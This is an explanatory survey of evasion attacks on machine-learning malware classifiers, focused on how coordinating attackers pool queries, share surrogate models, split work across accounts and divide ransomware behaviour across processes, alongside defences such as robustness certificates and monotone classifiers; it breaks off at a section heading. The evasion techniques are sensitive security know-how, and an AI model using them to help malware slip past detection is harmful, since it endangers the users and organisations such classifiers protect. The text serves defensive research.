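# Coordinated attackers and the evasion of malware classifiers

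## Malware classifiers, evasion and the ways attackers can coordinate

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a program as malicious or benign. Older antivirus products relied on signatures, which are fingerprints that only match malware analysts have already collected. A classifier learns patterns from many labelled examples, so it can also flag programs that nobody has examined.

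Malware authors respond to classifiers with evasion attacks, in which they change a malicious program until the classifier labels it benign, without removing its harmful behaviour. Researchers studying these attacks mostly assume one attacker working alone. Real attackers can share information, pass finished tools to one another or run many accounts at once, and a defence that works against an isolated attacker may fail against a group. Few experiments vary the number of attackers, so it is hard to establish how much attackers gain from coordination and what drawbacks it has for them.

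### From program to feature vector

A classifier takes numbers as input, so a feature mapping, usually written φ, turns a program z into a list of numbers x = φ(z), called the feature vector. The trained model then turns that vector into a label. In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) sort features by where they come from. Static features come from the file's bytes, its readable text and the header Windows uses to load it, all of which can be read without running the program. Dynamic features come from running the program in an isolated environment and logging which files it touches, which system settings it alters and which servers it contacts. Some features, such as calls to operating-system functions, can come from either source.

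*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public data set of more than 3.2 million files, in which the static features of each Windows program are represented by a list of 2,568 numbers. These record, among other things, how often each byte value occurs, whether the file contains any of 76 strings or string patterns, details of its digital signature, and 88 kinds of error or warning that arise when software parses the file. A standard classifier built from decision trees, trained on 52 weeks of files, caught 94.48% of the malware from the following 12 weeks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign files. At that rate, an organisation that scans a million harmless files would get 10,000 false alarms, and many uses need a rate below 0.1%. A stricter limit on false alarms requires a more lenient threshold, which makes it easier for attackers to evade detection.

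Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, had flagged at first. When they mixed these files with benign ones, the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of precision and detection on which 1 is perfect, was 0.57. It scored 0.90 on malware from families absent from the training data, even though malware made up a smaller share of that mix. So novelty alone does not explain why the 6,315 files were so hard to detect. The data do not show how the files' makers got past the scanners, or whether they had tested the files beforehand.

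To illustrate the attacker's problem, suppose a classifier checks a program for five yes-or-no features, adds up the weights of those present, and labels the program malicious if the total is 3 or more.

| Feature | Weight | Original program | Altered program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts files | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a fixed internet address | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Carries a valid publisher's signature | −3 | 0 | 0 |
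| Contains menus | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains a help text | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 (malicious) | 2 (benign) |

The program is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Its author cannot switch off the first feature, because encryption is how the program does harm. A valid signature is hard to obtain. The author can still add harmless material, which moves the vector from (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), across the boundary between the two labels.

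### Why the program must keep working

An attacker on an image classifier can brighten every pixel by a tiny amount and still have a valid picture. Software does not allow this kind of change. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, a study of defences against query attacks on malware classifiers, point out that an attacker cannot add 0.05 to a system function call, because the call is either present or absent.

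Nor can the attacker choose a convenient vector and work backwards to a program. Many programs share one vector, and some vectors belong to no working program at all. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, treat this inverse feature-mapping problem formally. The attacker has to search among real programs for a sequence of transformations T such that the classifier labels φ(T(z)) benign. Four constraints limit the search:

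- the transformations that the attacker is able to carry out automatically;
- the behaviour that must survive them, which the attacker can only check by testing, because no general procedure decides whether two programs behave alike;
- plausibility to a human analyst;
- robustness to preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code before the classifier runs.

Changes can also have side effects. A real classifier has far more features than the toy one, so borrowed code that supplies menus might also switch on a feature with a positive weight, which would cancel part of the attacker's gain. Ling and colleagues conclude that an attack that ends with an altered feature vector has produced "adversarial" features but no adversarial malware, because a matching file may not exist and the classifier may still label the closest real file malicious.

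These constraints make evasion harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware classifiers that meets all four and tested it with a data set of 170,000 apps. It evaded both a well-known classifier and a version hardened against attack. Generating an adversarial app took a few minutes on average.

### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the usual labels for how much an attacker knows about a model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between and may, for instance, know the features but not the model's parameters. White-box experiments test the worst case, and their success rates do not apply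 to attackers without inside knowledge.

A black-box attacker has two main routes. In a query attack, the attacker submits a version of the program, uses the classifier's answer to choose the next change, and repeats. This is easier when the classifier returns a score rather than only a label, because the attacker can see from a score whether a change helped a little. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though this figure is for machine-learning classifiers in general, not malware classifiers in particular. In a surrogate attack, the attacker trains a model to imitate the target, attacks this copy with full knowledge of it, and submits the result to the real classifier. Success depends on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.

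The evasion rate measures how well either route works. If an attacker alters n malicious programs and the classifier then labels s of them benign, the rate is s/n.

Some researchers doubt that much of this describes real attackers. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object that published attacks assume unlimited, unnoticed queries, when in practice a stream of probing queries is highly visible and gives a defender time to react. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose creators had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than any optimisation method. If probing is visible, attackers benefit from spreading it out. They may also find it more useful to borrow a trick than to run a joint research programme if they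 prefer simple methods.

### Four forms of coordination

Several accounts can split the queries of one attack between them. Against the toy classifier, one account submits the program with menus added, another with a help text, and another with both. All the answers go into a common log, and each new query depends on everything in it, so the participants have to share the malware and the answers while the attack is running. Splitting the queries undermines any defence that judges each account by its own history, such as a cap on queries per user or a stateful defence that looks for suspiciously similar submissions within one account. Rashid and Such note that Sybil accounts, which look independent but belong to one party, defeat account-based designs, so their own system compares queries from all users.

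**Sharing results or surrogate models.** After an attack, attackers can share a set of changes that worked, a record of queries and answers, or a surrogate model trained on that record. Timing matters much less here, and the attackers need never meet. This sharing breaks the assumption that every attacker must make many queries to evade the classifier. Someone who receives a good surrogate can do all the trial and error offline and submit a single file, so a monitor that looks for long runs of related queries won't find any. The value of what is shared depends on transferability and on whether the same changes work for other programs. A universal perturbation, one fixed set of changes that makes many samples evade, would be the most valuable thing to share.

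**Giving different attacks to different parties.** A group may also share only a plan. One member adds harmless content, another disguises the code, another alters how the program behaves when it runs, and each sends a version to the target. They need to agree on little more than who tries what. Evaluations that test a defence against one attack at a time, and take the worst result as the level of risk, miss the combined effect. Suppose three attacks each evade on 10% of samples. Together they evade on 30% if they succeed on different samples, but only 10% if they succeed on the same ones. A robustness certificate avoids this problem because it proves that no change within a stated set can alter the label of a given input, so it holds for any number of attackers whose changes stay inside the set.

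**Dividing the malicious behaviour.** The last form needs no queries. Behavioural detectors commonly derive their features from the activity of individual processes (running programs or parts of them). *The Naked Sun* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2019) distributes the work of ransomware over a small set of cooperating processes, so that the attack avoids producing significant behavioural features. The processes need access to the same machine and a division of tasks, which in practice suggests a single author. The attack violates the assumption that all of the harmful behaviour occurs within the unit the classifier scores. A more accurate model of single processes would not fix this, so the defender would have to combine evidence across processes.

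### Who is coordinating

The word "coordinated" can hide three quite different situations.

Attackers can coordinate as independent parties, each with its own aims, but sharing is risky. A partner might pass on a false result, sell the surrogate model to a rival, or use a shared trick so carelessly that antivirus companies find it and block it for everyone. Partners may also prefer to wait for others to query the classifier. Payment can replace trust, as it does in criminal markets for evasion services.

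In another form of coordination, one party runs many accounts. This operator has no partners to persuade and can freely use what each account learns, but is limited by the price of accounts and network addresses and by the risk that a common pattern links them. In the defender's records, a single operator and a group of separate attackers can look identical, since both appear as a set of accounts sending related files. They call for different remedies, though. Making accounts expensive hurts the single operator, who needs many of them, but hardly affects a group whose members each have one already. Undermining trust between partners can only work against a group.

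In the remaining case, a single attacker combines several methods or defeats several classifiers at once, with no coordination between parties or accounts. *Adversarial Patterns* (2022), on Android malware classifiers, describes a way of combining methods called an "ensemble attack", which modifies one malware sample using multiple attacks and several sets of permitted changes.

The clearest example with several targets is *MultiEvasion*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues. Defenders are often advised to run several classifiers on each file, since a program tailored to evade one may not evade the next. Liu and colleagues first confirmed this reasoning. They used five variants of three existing methods to alter 200 malicious Windows programs so that they would evade one neural network, then submitted the results to that network and a second one. The best variants evaded the first network more than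 99% of the time, but no variant evaded both more than 5.6% of the time. Since nearly all of those programs evaded the first network, the 5.6% is close to a direct measure of how often evasion transfers to the second. This low rate suggests that attackers would gain little by reusing each other's altered files.

The paper's own attack computes a separate set of changes for each network and keeps only those that push both networks towards the benign label. With this method, 99.5% of programs evaded both networks. The rate was 96.4% when one of the two classifiers worked from an image made from the program's bytes. Adding a third network cut the rate to 18.3%, or 24.4% with a slower way of computing the changes. Both figures required the largest allowance of altered bytes in the experiment. With half that allowance, the rate was 2% or less.

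The method suggests one reason for the collapse. If each network's preferred direction of change were random, two networks would agree at half of the positions and three at only a quarter. But Liu and colleagues tried only one set of three networks, so the third may simply have been hard to evade. Their attacker also had white-box access to every classifier, far more than most outsiders have. The experiment is good evidence that two similar classifiers are a weak defence against a well-informed attacker. It involved only one attacker, so it doesn't show what several could do together.

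### Two measures of success

Liu and colleagues redefine the evasion rate for several classifiers as the share of programs that defeat all of them. With several attackers, the natural question is whether at least one got through, and the answer can change independently of the average.

Let k attackers have success probabilities p₁ to p_k. The average evasion rate per attacker is (p₁ + … + p_k)/k. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

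1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k).

If ten attackers each have a 10% chance of evading a classifier, their average success rate is 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how their attempts are related. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten send the same altered file to the same fixed classifier, they succeed or fail together, so the chance is only 10%. If they divide the possibilities so that exactly one of them always succeeds, the chance is 100%.

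Coordination can therefore raise the attackers' average chance of success while lowering the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose the ten attackers adopt a shared surrogate that triples each one's chance to 30%, but makes them all succeed or fail with the same file. The chance that at least one gets through then falls from 65% to 30%. Giving different attacks to different parties may instead raise the chance of at least one success, even if it does not improve the typical member's chance.

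The measure that matters depends on what the attackers want. A crew that sends malware to thousands of unrelated victims depends on the average evasion rate for its profit. A group trying to enter one company's network needs only one success, so a defence with a low average evasion rate may still leave that company exposed. However, the formula leaves out the defender's reaction. Nine failed attempts give an analyst nine samples to study, and if the first leads to a block on the rest, the later attackers are less likely to succeed than they were at the start.

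## Theory of how much pooled queries save

The theory of query attacks began with research on spam filters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs to get a message past a filter without knowing how the filter works. Their bounds, and those of later researchers, count queries regardless of who sends them, so they also apply to a group. The methods behind these bounds show which work a group has to do only once.

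### The attacker's goal and the linear case

The attacker starts with the message or program they would most like to send, xᵃ, which the classifier flags. Lowd and Meek measure the cost of sending some other version x as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker wants the cheapest version that the classifier labels benign, or one whose cost is within a fixed factor of the cheapest. They don't need an accurate copy of the classifier. Lowd and Meek count an attack as efficient if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the classifier's description.

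The theory assumes that the attacker knows the classifier's features, can submit any feature vector and see its label, and has one malicious and one benign example. It also assumes that the classifier doesn't change during the attack.

A linear classifier flags x when the weighted sum w·x exceeds a threshold T. If features can take any numerical value, the attacker starts with the malicious example and changes its features one at a time to match the benign one. The label must flip after one of these changes, so at most n queries for n features reveal a feature that affects the label. A binary search on that feature then finds a point almost exactly on the boundary. The attacker moves each other feature from that point until the label flips, and the distance shows how heavily the classifier weighs that feature. Finally, the attacker returns to xᵃ and changes only the feature with the highest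 ratio of weight to cost, searching for the smallest change that works. The resulting cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any small ε the attacker chooses in advance.

Most of these queries do not depend on the attacker's own program. This is close to the best case for pooling, because the weights are the same for everyone. One attacker could measure them and share them, and each recipient would need to run only the last search.

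Yes-or-no features are harder to handle. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A feature with a tiny weight matters only if the other features can bring the total almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination can be as hard as choosing numbers from a long list that add up to an exact target.

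They avoid this by leaving most of the weights unknown. The attacker starts from the benign example, lists its differences from xᵃ, and then undoes one difference, or replaces two with one, whenever the label stays benign. If all changes count equally, the final version needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. But this search depends on one attacker's xᵃ, so less of it is useful to other attackers.

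Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. An attacker who could add or remove any of 23,000 English words needed a median of 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. A list of 1,000 random words did just as well, at 23,000 and 9,000, so the saving came from having fewer words to try, not from knowing which words were good. The shorter lists required more changes to the message. Against the first filter, the median rose from 23 changes to 34 with the common words and 31 with the random ones.

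These counts leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered, 16.3% against one filter and 27.6% against the other. They also come from spam filtering and from an algorithm that Lowd and Meek designed for easy analysis, so they don't indicate how many queries an attacker would need against a malware classifier. Still, they show that a lone attacker can cut queries about tenfold by accepting a less elegant result, and the savings from pooling have to be compared with that option.

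### Searching without learning the classifier

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers whose malicious or benign region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere. Nelson and colleagues show that an attacker can often evade such a classifier without learning its boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex region.

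Suppose the malicious region is convex and the cost is the weighted sum above. The attacker picks a cost C and tests the 2D points at that cost that raise or lower just one of the D features. If the classifier flags all of them, convexity guarantees that it also flags every other point with cost at most C, so evasion must cost more than C. If it labels any of them benign, the attacker has an evading point at cost C. Either result narrows the range of possible values for the minimum evasion cost, and the attacker repeats the test with C in the middle of the remaining range.

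If the search takes L such steps, this method uses at most 2DL queries, and a refined version needs on the order of L + √L·D. To guarantee success, any method needs at least D or L queries, whichever is larger. If the benign region is the convex one, a randomised method needs on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The measure of cost makes a great difference. If the attacker measures change by ordinary straight-line distance and the malicious region is convex, Nelson and colleagues prove that the worst case needs at least

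α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1).

With 100 features and an attacker who will accept twice the minimum cost (ε = 1), the bound is about 1.3 million queries. Ten attackers could split these into shares of about 130,000, but ten more features would multiply the total by about four. Pooling at best divides the work by the number of attackers, so it helps little when the total grows exponentially with the number of features.

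These lower bounds apply to attackers who require a nearly minimal change and face a worst-case classifier. An attacker who accepts any working evasion can succeed with far fewer queries, which is one reason the bounds are consistent with NIST's figure of under 1,000 queries for typical recent attacks.

The efficient search is also less useful to share than the linear one. All its queries radiate from xᵃ, so a second attacker with a different program has to run a new search, even if the old answers rule out some possibilities. Nelson and colleagues add that centring the queries on xᵃ makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer.

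### Why program features strain the theory

Both methods rely on changing a single feature by a precise amount. A yes-or-no feature has no range to halve, and if an edit also changes other features, the attacker learns only the combined effect of the changes, not the weight of any one feature. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse feature-mapping problem is also an obstacle to their method.

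Many malware classifiers also fall outside the two families. Ensembles of decision trees, such as the classifier Joyce and colleagues trained, need not have a convex region on either side. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that finding any input to which a given tree ensemble assigns the desired label is NP-complete, even for someone who has the whole model. This worst-case result gives defenders little assurance, because most attackers already have a benign program to start from, and the trees used in practice may be much easier to search than those in the proof.

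The assumption that the classifier stays fixed matters most for pooling. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge that defeats a classifier today would be any use after the classifier is retrained. If it would not, a group has only until the next update to use what it has learned.

### What pooling saves

In a simple model, let S be the number of queries that yield knowledge useful to every attacker, such as the weights of a linear classifier, and let P be the number each attacker needs for their own program. If k attackers work alone, they need k(S + P) queries in total. If they make the S queries once and share the results, they need S + kP, which saves (k − 1)S queries.

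The following figures are illustrations, not measurements, for ten attackers who would each need 1,000 queries alone.

| Shared part S | Own part P | Total if alone | Total if pooled | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,900 | 5.3 times |
| 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 5,500 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 900 | 10,000 | 9,100 | 1.1 times |

When S is small relative to P, pooling saves very little, however large the group is. As k grows, the reduction approaches 1 + S/P, which is 10 in the top row but only 1.11 in the bottom one. A defender assessing how dangerous a group is should therefore first estimate how much of the search is common to all its members, and consider the group's size only if that common part is large.

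In the top row, each member of the group sends 190 queries on average instead of 1,000. A cap of 200 queries per account would stop every lone attacker, but it would stop none of the ten partners if they shared the work evenly.

The model leaves out the effort of communicating and assumes that every shared answer is true, but whether rivals would share honestly depends on their incentives. It also treats S as equally useful to everyone. Against the same classifier, two ransomware authors with similar programs may have a much larger common part than a ransomware author and a spyware author may have.

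### Buying time with extra queries

A group can also finish sooner than one attacker, though some ways of dividing the work increase the total number of queries.

Suppose an attacker wants to locate a threshold to one part in 1,024. Sending one query at a time, they can halve the range with each answer and finish in ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If 31 accounts each send a query at the same moment, the answers cut the range into 32 parts, and two rounds are enough because 32² = 1,024. The group finishes in a fifth of the time but uses 62 queries instead of 10. In general, m queries per round for r rounds can distinguish (m + 1)ʳ positions. These examples again serve only as illustrations:

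| Queries per round | Rounds | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

The extra queries are needed because attackers choose them before the earlier answers arrive. The search by Nelson and colleagues has the same tradeoff. An attacker can submit all 2D points of a round at once, but submitting them one at a time makes it possible to stop at the first benign answer.

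Attackers can split independent searches among several accounts without making more queries in total. In Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers, once the attacker has a point on the boundary, measuring one feature's weight doesn't depend on the result for any other. Ten accounts could each take a tenth of the features and finish this stage about ten times sooner.

Speed matters if the defender retrains often. Suppose each account can send 100 queries a day without attracting attention, and that S = 900 and P = 100 as before. A lone attacker needs ten days. If ten partners can split the shared part freely, they finish it on the first day and their own programs on the second. Weekly retraining could make the lone attacker's early answers obsolete before the attack is complete, but the group would have several days left to use its results.

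### Why correlated success matters

Saving queries does not guarantee that more attacks get through, because shared knowledge can make attackers succeed or fail together. If five attackers each have a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.67 when their attempts are independent but only 0.2 when they are fully correlated. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but fully correlated attackers all succeed a fifth of the time and all fail otherwise.

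The linear theory shows how pooling can produce this correlation. The evasion that takes the least effort changes the feature with the highest ratio of weight to effort. Attackers who share the same weights and need the same effort to change each feature will all pick the same one, so a single mistake in the shared measurements or a single correction by the defender can make every attempt fail. A group that wants at least one success could share the measurements but assign a different change to each member, though some members would then have to make changes that take more effort than the one they would have chosen.

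### Robustness certificates

All the savings described so far come from learning about the classifier. That knowledge is useless within the set of changes that a robustness certificate covers, however many attackers share it.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) provides such certificates for edit distance, the number of bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. It assumes the attacker has unlimited computation and full knowledge of the model and its source of randomness, so pooling queries could not help.

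Their method makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy at random with probability p, and has a base classifier vote on what is left. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of them, and the remaining bytes are the same as they would have been without the attack. At worst, every other vote changes sides. If a share μ of the votes was for "malicious", at least μ − (1 − pʳ) still is. With two labels and a simple majority, the label is safe as long as this stays above one half, so the certified radius is

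r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

For example, if the method deletes 99.5% of bytes and 99% of votes are "malicious", the certificate covers 134 bytes. Unanimous votes would raise this only to 138. A larger radius requires deleting even more of the file, which leaves the base classifier with less of it to classify.

Huang and colleagues achieved 91% certified accuracy at a distance of 128 bytes with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. That is, the classifier labelled 91% of test files correctly with a certified distance of at least 128 bytes. They describe the effect of the random deletion on ordinary accuracy as minor, but each certificate takes on the order of 1,000 runs of the base model. Because the method estimates the vote from a sample, the certificate holds only with high probability.

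A limit of 128 bytes is small, since real evasion attacks often add whole blocks of content, and adding a few thousand bytes puts a program far outside the certified set. Partners can also exceed the limit by merging their changes. If two of them have each altered a different 100 bytes of the same program, a version with both sets of changes is 200 edits from the original.

A certificate applies to only one file, so a larger group of attackers also has more chances to find a program that can evade the classifier. If ten attackers bring ten unrelated programs, each with an independent 91% chance of having a certificate, the chance that all ten have one is only 39%. A program without a certificate may still be impossible to use for evasion.

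Another family of certificates replaces random deletion with a fixed division of the file. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) splits a file into equal chunks, classifies each one, and takes a majority vote. There are few enough chunks to count every vote, so the certificate is exact. If a file has 100 chunks and the classifier calls 80 of them malicious, an attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch touching 29 chunks can at most reduce the vote to 51 against 49, so the label holds. If each chunk is 10,000 bytes, that stretch could be about 280,000 bytes long. But changing one byte in each of 30 malicious chunks could produce a tie, which the certificate doesn't cover. This design suits a defender who expects large blocks of added material, whereas random deletion protects against small changes anywhere in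 the file.

DRSM, an earlier system, applied the same kind of de-randomised smoothing to MalConv. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) continues this work, comparing smoothed malware classifiers with ordinary ones on clean data and under synthetic noise. Random noise is a weaker test than changes chosen deliberately by an attacker, so the evidence for robustness against attackers has to come mainly from the proof.

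*AdaptDel* (2025) addresses a weakness of deleting bytes at a fixed rate. A rate of 99.5% leaves about 5,000 bytes of a million-byte file but only five bytes of a 1,000-byte one. *AdaptDel* varies the rate with the input, including its length, and still derives an edit-distance certificate. It reports a better balance of accuracy and certified distance over a wider range of inputs. A defender can therefore certify larger distances with less loss of accuracy, but changes beyond the certified distance remain uncovered.

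### Monotone classifiers

With a monotone classifier, if every feature of an altered program x′ is at least as high as the same feature of the original x, then the score f(x′) is at least f(x). Once the classifier flags a program, an attacker cannot make it look benign by adding features, however many they add. This guarantee does not cover changes that lower a feature.

In the toy classifier of the previous section, the ransomware escaped detection because menus and a help text had negative weights. A monotone version would give both zero weight, so the altered program would keep its score of 4. But it would also raise false alarms for harmless software, such as an unsigned backup program that encrypts files, contacts a fixed address and has menus and a help text. That program's score would rise from 2 to 4.

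Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this drawback on more than 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. They identified which features of an existing classifier an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They kept library imports, for example, because an attacker can easily add an unused import but may break the program by removing a needed one. They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, since an attacker can change those at will. They reversed the feature for a trusted publisher's signature, so that it is 1 when the signature is missing. In total, they kept about half of the 200,000 features.

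Over five test periods, each later than its training data, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the monotone rule and how much from the discarded features.

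They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program whenever either classifier did. One such combination detected 73% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The monotone classifier accounted for 56 percentage points, which attackers cannot reduce through the permitted changes, however many queries they share. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17 points, and a group could still work together to evade it.

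The guarantee covers only malware that the classifier already detects, so newly written malware can escape without anyone altering a detected sample. The monotone classifier trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57% of malware in the following period, but in June 2014 it detected 44% and raised more false alarms.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the same rule to behaviour. It proposes models that read a log of a program's actions, where each new line can raise but never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. An attacker therefore can't lower the estimate by adding harmless activity, but may lower it by moving harmful activity into another process, which removes lines from the log. Microsoft says more generally that an attacker can still evade a monotonic model by removing malicious features.

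More recent work aims to reduce the loss of accuracy. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that, if the features are suitably processed, every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one. In principle, then, the monotone rule need not reduce accuracy, but the right features are hard to find.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, propose one way to do this for Android apps. Their system, MalSets, uses a text model to turn each feature's name into a list of numbers. It then keeps the highest value at each position across all the app's features and passes the result to a monotone classifier. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them. The text model can also handle names that did not exist during training, which matters because 85% of the distinct names in the test period were new.

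Over a 30-month test, none of five families of attack evaded MalSets, even when the attackers had full knowledge of the system. The design already guarantees this result for attacks that only add features. The more informative result is the state-of-the-art accuracy that Herzog and colleagues report without an attack, which would remove much of the loss of accuracy that Incer and colleagues measured. They tested only Android apps and excluded feature removal and obfuscation, though they consider both feasible for attackers.

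Merging changes can take a group outside a guarantee based on edit distance but not outside a monotone one, because any combination of additions is still an addition. A group could, however, weaken the assumption that removals are hard. Incer and colleagues trust imports because an attacker who removes one must find another way to do the same job. One attacker might spend weeks on a replacement that others can then use in minutes. The pooling formula applies to this engineering work as well as to queries, with a large S and a small P. The proof would still hold for any number of attackers, but fewer of them would have a reason to stay within the changes it covers.

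## Theory of when attackers gain from cooperating

The query bounds assume that attackers share what they learn. Whether they would share depends on what each gains, which is a question for game theory. But most game models of classification have only one attacker, and their results don't always apply to a group.

### Games with one attacker

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant, who knows the classifier, can change an input from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Jury wants its labels for the changed inputs to match the true labels of the originals. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the change, so a change is worth making only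 if it costs less than 2.

Their running example is a school that admits students by the number of books at home, which parents can inflate by buying books. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students from homes with at least 100 books do well, that admission is worth 2 to a household, and that each extra book costs 0.05. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, every household with at least 61 books will get in, since 39 more books cost only 1.95. If it publishes a cutoff of 139, households with 100 books will still buy the 39 they need, but those with 99 would need 40, which cost as much as admission is worth, so they don't buy them. The stricter cutoff classifies everyone correctly because it allows for the gaming.

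Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best result when the cost function is "separable", which roughly means that each state has a cost that doesn't depend on how Contestant reached it. For general cost functions, even approximating the best result is NP-hard. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming.

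The order of moves fits malware, since a company releases a classifier and attackers then respond. The assumption about what attackers know fits less well, because most attackers cannot see the classifier. Although Contestant chooses changes for a whole population of inputs, it is one player with one payoff, so the game cannot represent one attacker helping another or holding something back.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, have the two sides move at the same time and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An attacker who chooses attack v receives

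R(v) − c_d if the classifier flags v, and R(v) if it does not.

The attacker keeps the reward R(v) even when caught, like the maker of a malicious phone app that earns money before the store removes it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms.

Dritsoula and colleagues find that the defender must randomise. If the defender always used the same cutoff, the attacker would stay just under it, and the defender would then want to lower it. In equilibrium, the defender mixes cutoffs on the attacker's reward, and the attacker imitates normal behaviour within the range of attacks that pay best. An attacker who uses both a modest attack and a greedy one must expect the same payoff from each, so the greedy one has to face a higher chance of detection:

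difference in detection probability = difference in reward / c_d.

With rewards of 10 and 14 and a detection cost of 20, the defender has to flag the higher-reward attack 20 percentage points more often. Dritsoula and colleagues interpret the detection cost, c_d, as the value of the future attacks that an attacker loses after exposure. This interpretation matters when several attackers depend on the same method.

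### Uncertainty about the attacker

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) includes several "types" of attacker, but they represent the defender's uncertainty about what a single attacker wants, rather than a group of attackers. Each type has its own gains from detected and undetected attacks, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender can play optimally with randomised threshold classifiers described by a small number of parameters, however many possible inputs there are.

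This is a model of one attacker whose identity is uncertain. If the defender expects a ransomware author with probability 0.7 and a spyware author with probability 0.3, the best classifier has the best average result against the two, weighted by those probabilities. The spyware author's choice never changes what the ransomware author knows or earns. Roussillon and Loiseau point out that the attacker types' actions are unrelated, so the equilibrium is the same as if each type maximised its own payoff.

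Adding more types would not change this. Both players also know every parameter of the basic game except the attacker's type, which only the attacker knows. Attackers would therefore have nothing to tell each other about the classifier. A model of cooperation must link attackers through shared knowledge, shared profits or a shared risk of exposure.

### Learning from peers

The simplest way for attackers to gain from cooperating is to share knowledge. Hardt and colleagues note that secrecy isn't a robust defence, because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often learn it from the classifier's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) considers an unpublished classifier that people must learn about from their peers, and Barsotti and colleagues (2022) study people who imitate one another.

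The school example shows why information from peers is valuable. Suppose the school keeps its simple cutoff of 100 books secret, and a household with 70 books knows only of a family who got in with 110. Matching that family would take 40 more books and cost 2, so the household doesn't bother. If a neighbour reports getting in with 100, the household needs only 30 more books, which cost 1.50, and gaming becomes worthwhile. The report saves the household from buying 10 extra books as a margin of safety, though each book costs the same as before.

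For a malware author, that margin consists of extra changes made just in case. Each one takes work and may break the program. An author who copies a peer's successful change doesn't even need to know why it worked.

Secrecy can also hurt the defender. With the stricter cutoff of 139, good applicants who have between 100 and 138 books need to know the rule to meet it, and secrecy would keep some of them out. Malware classification has less of this problem, because most honest developers do not adjust their programs to satisfy a classifier. Secrecy therefore does less harm in malware classification than in admissions, but its benefit shrinks as attackers compare results.

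### Attackers who split their profits

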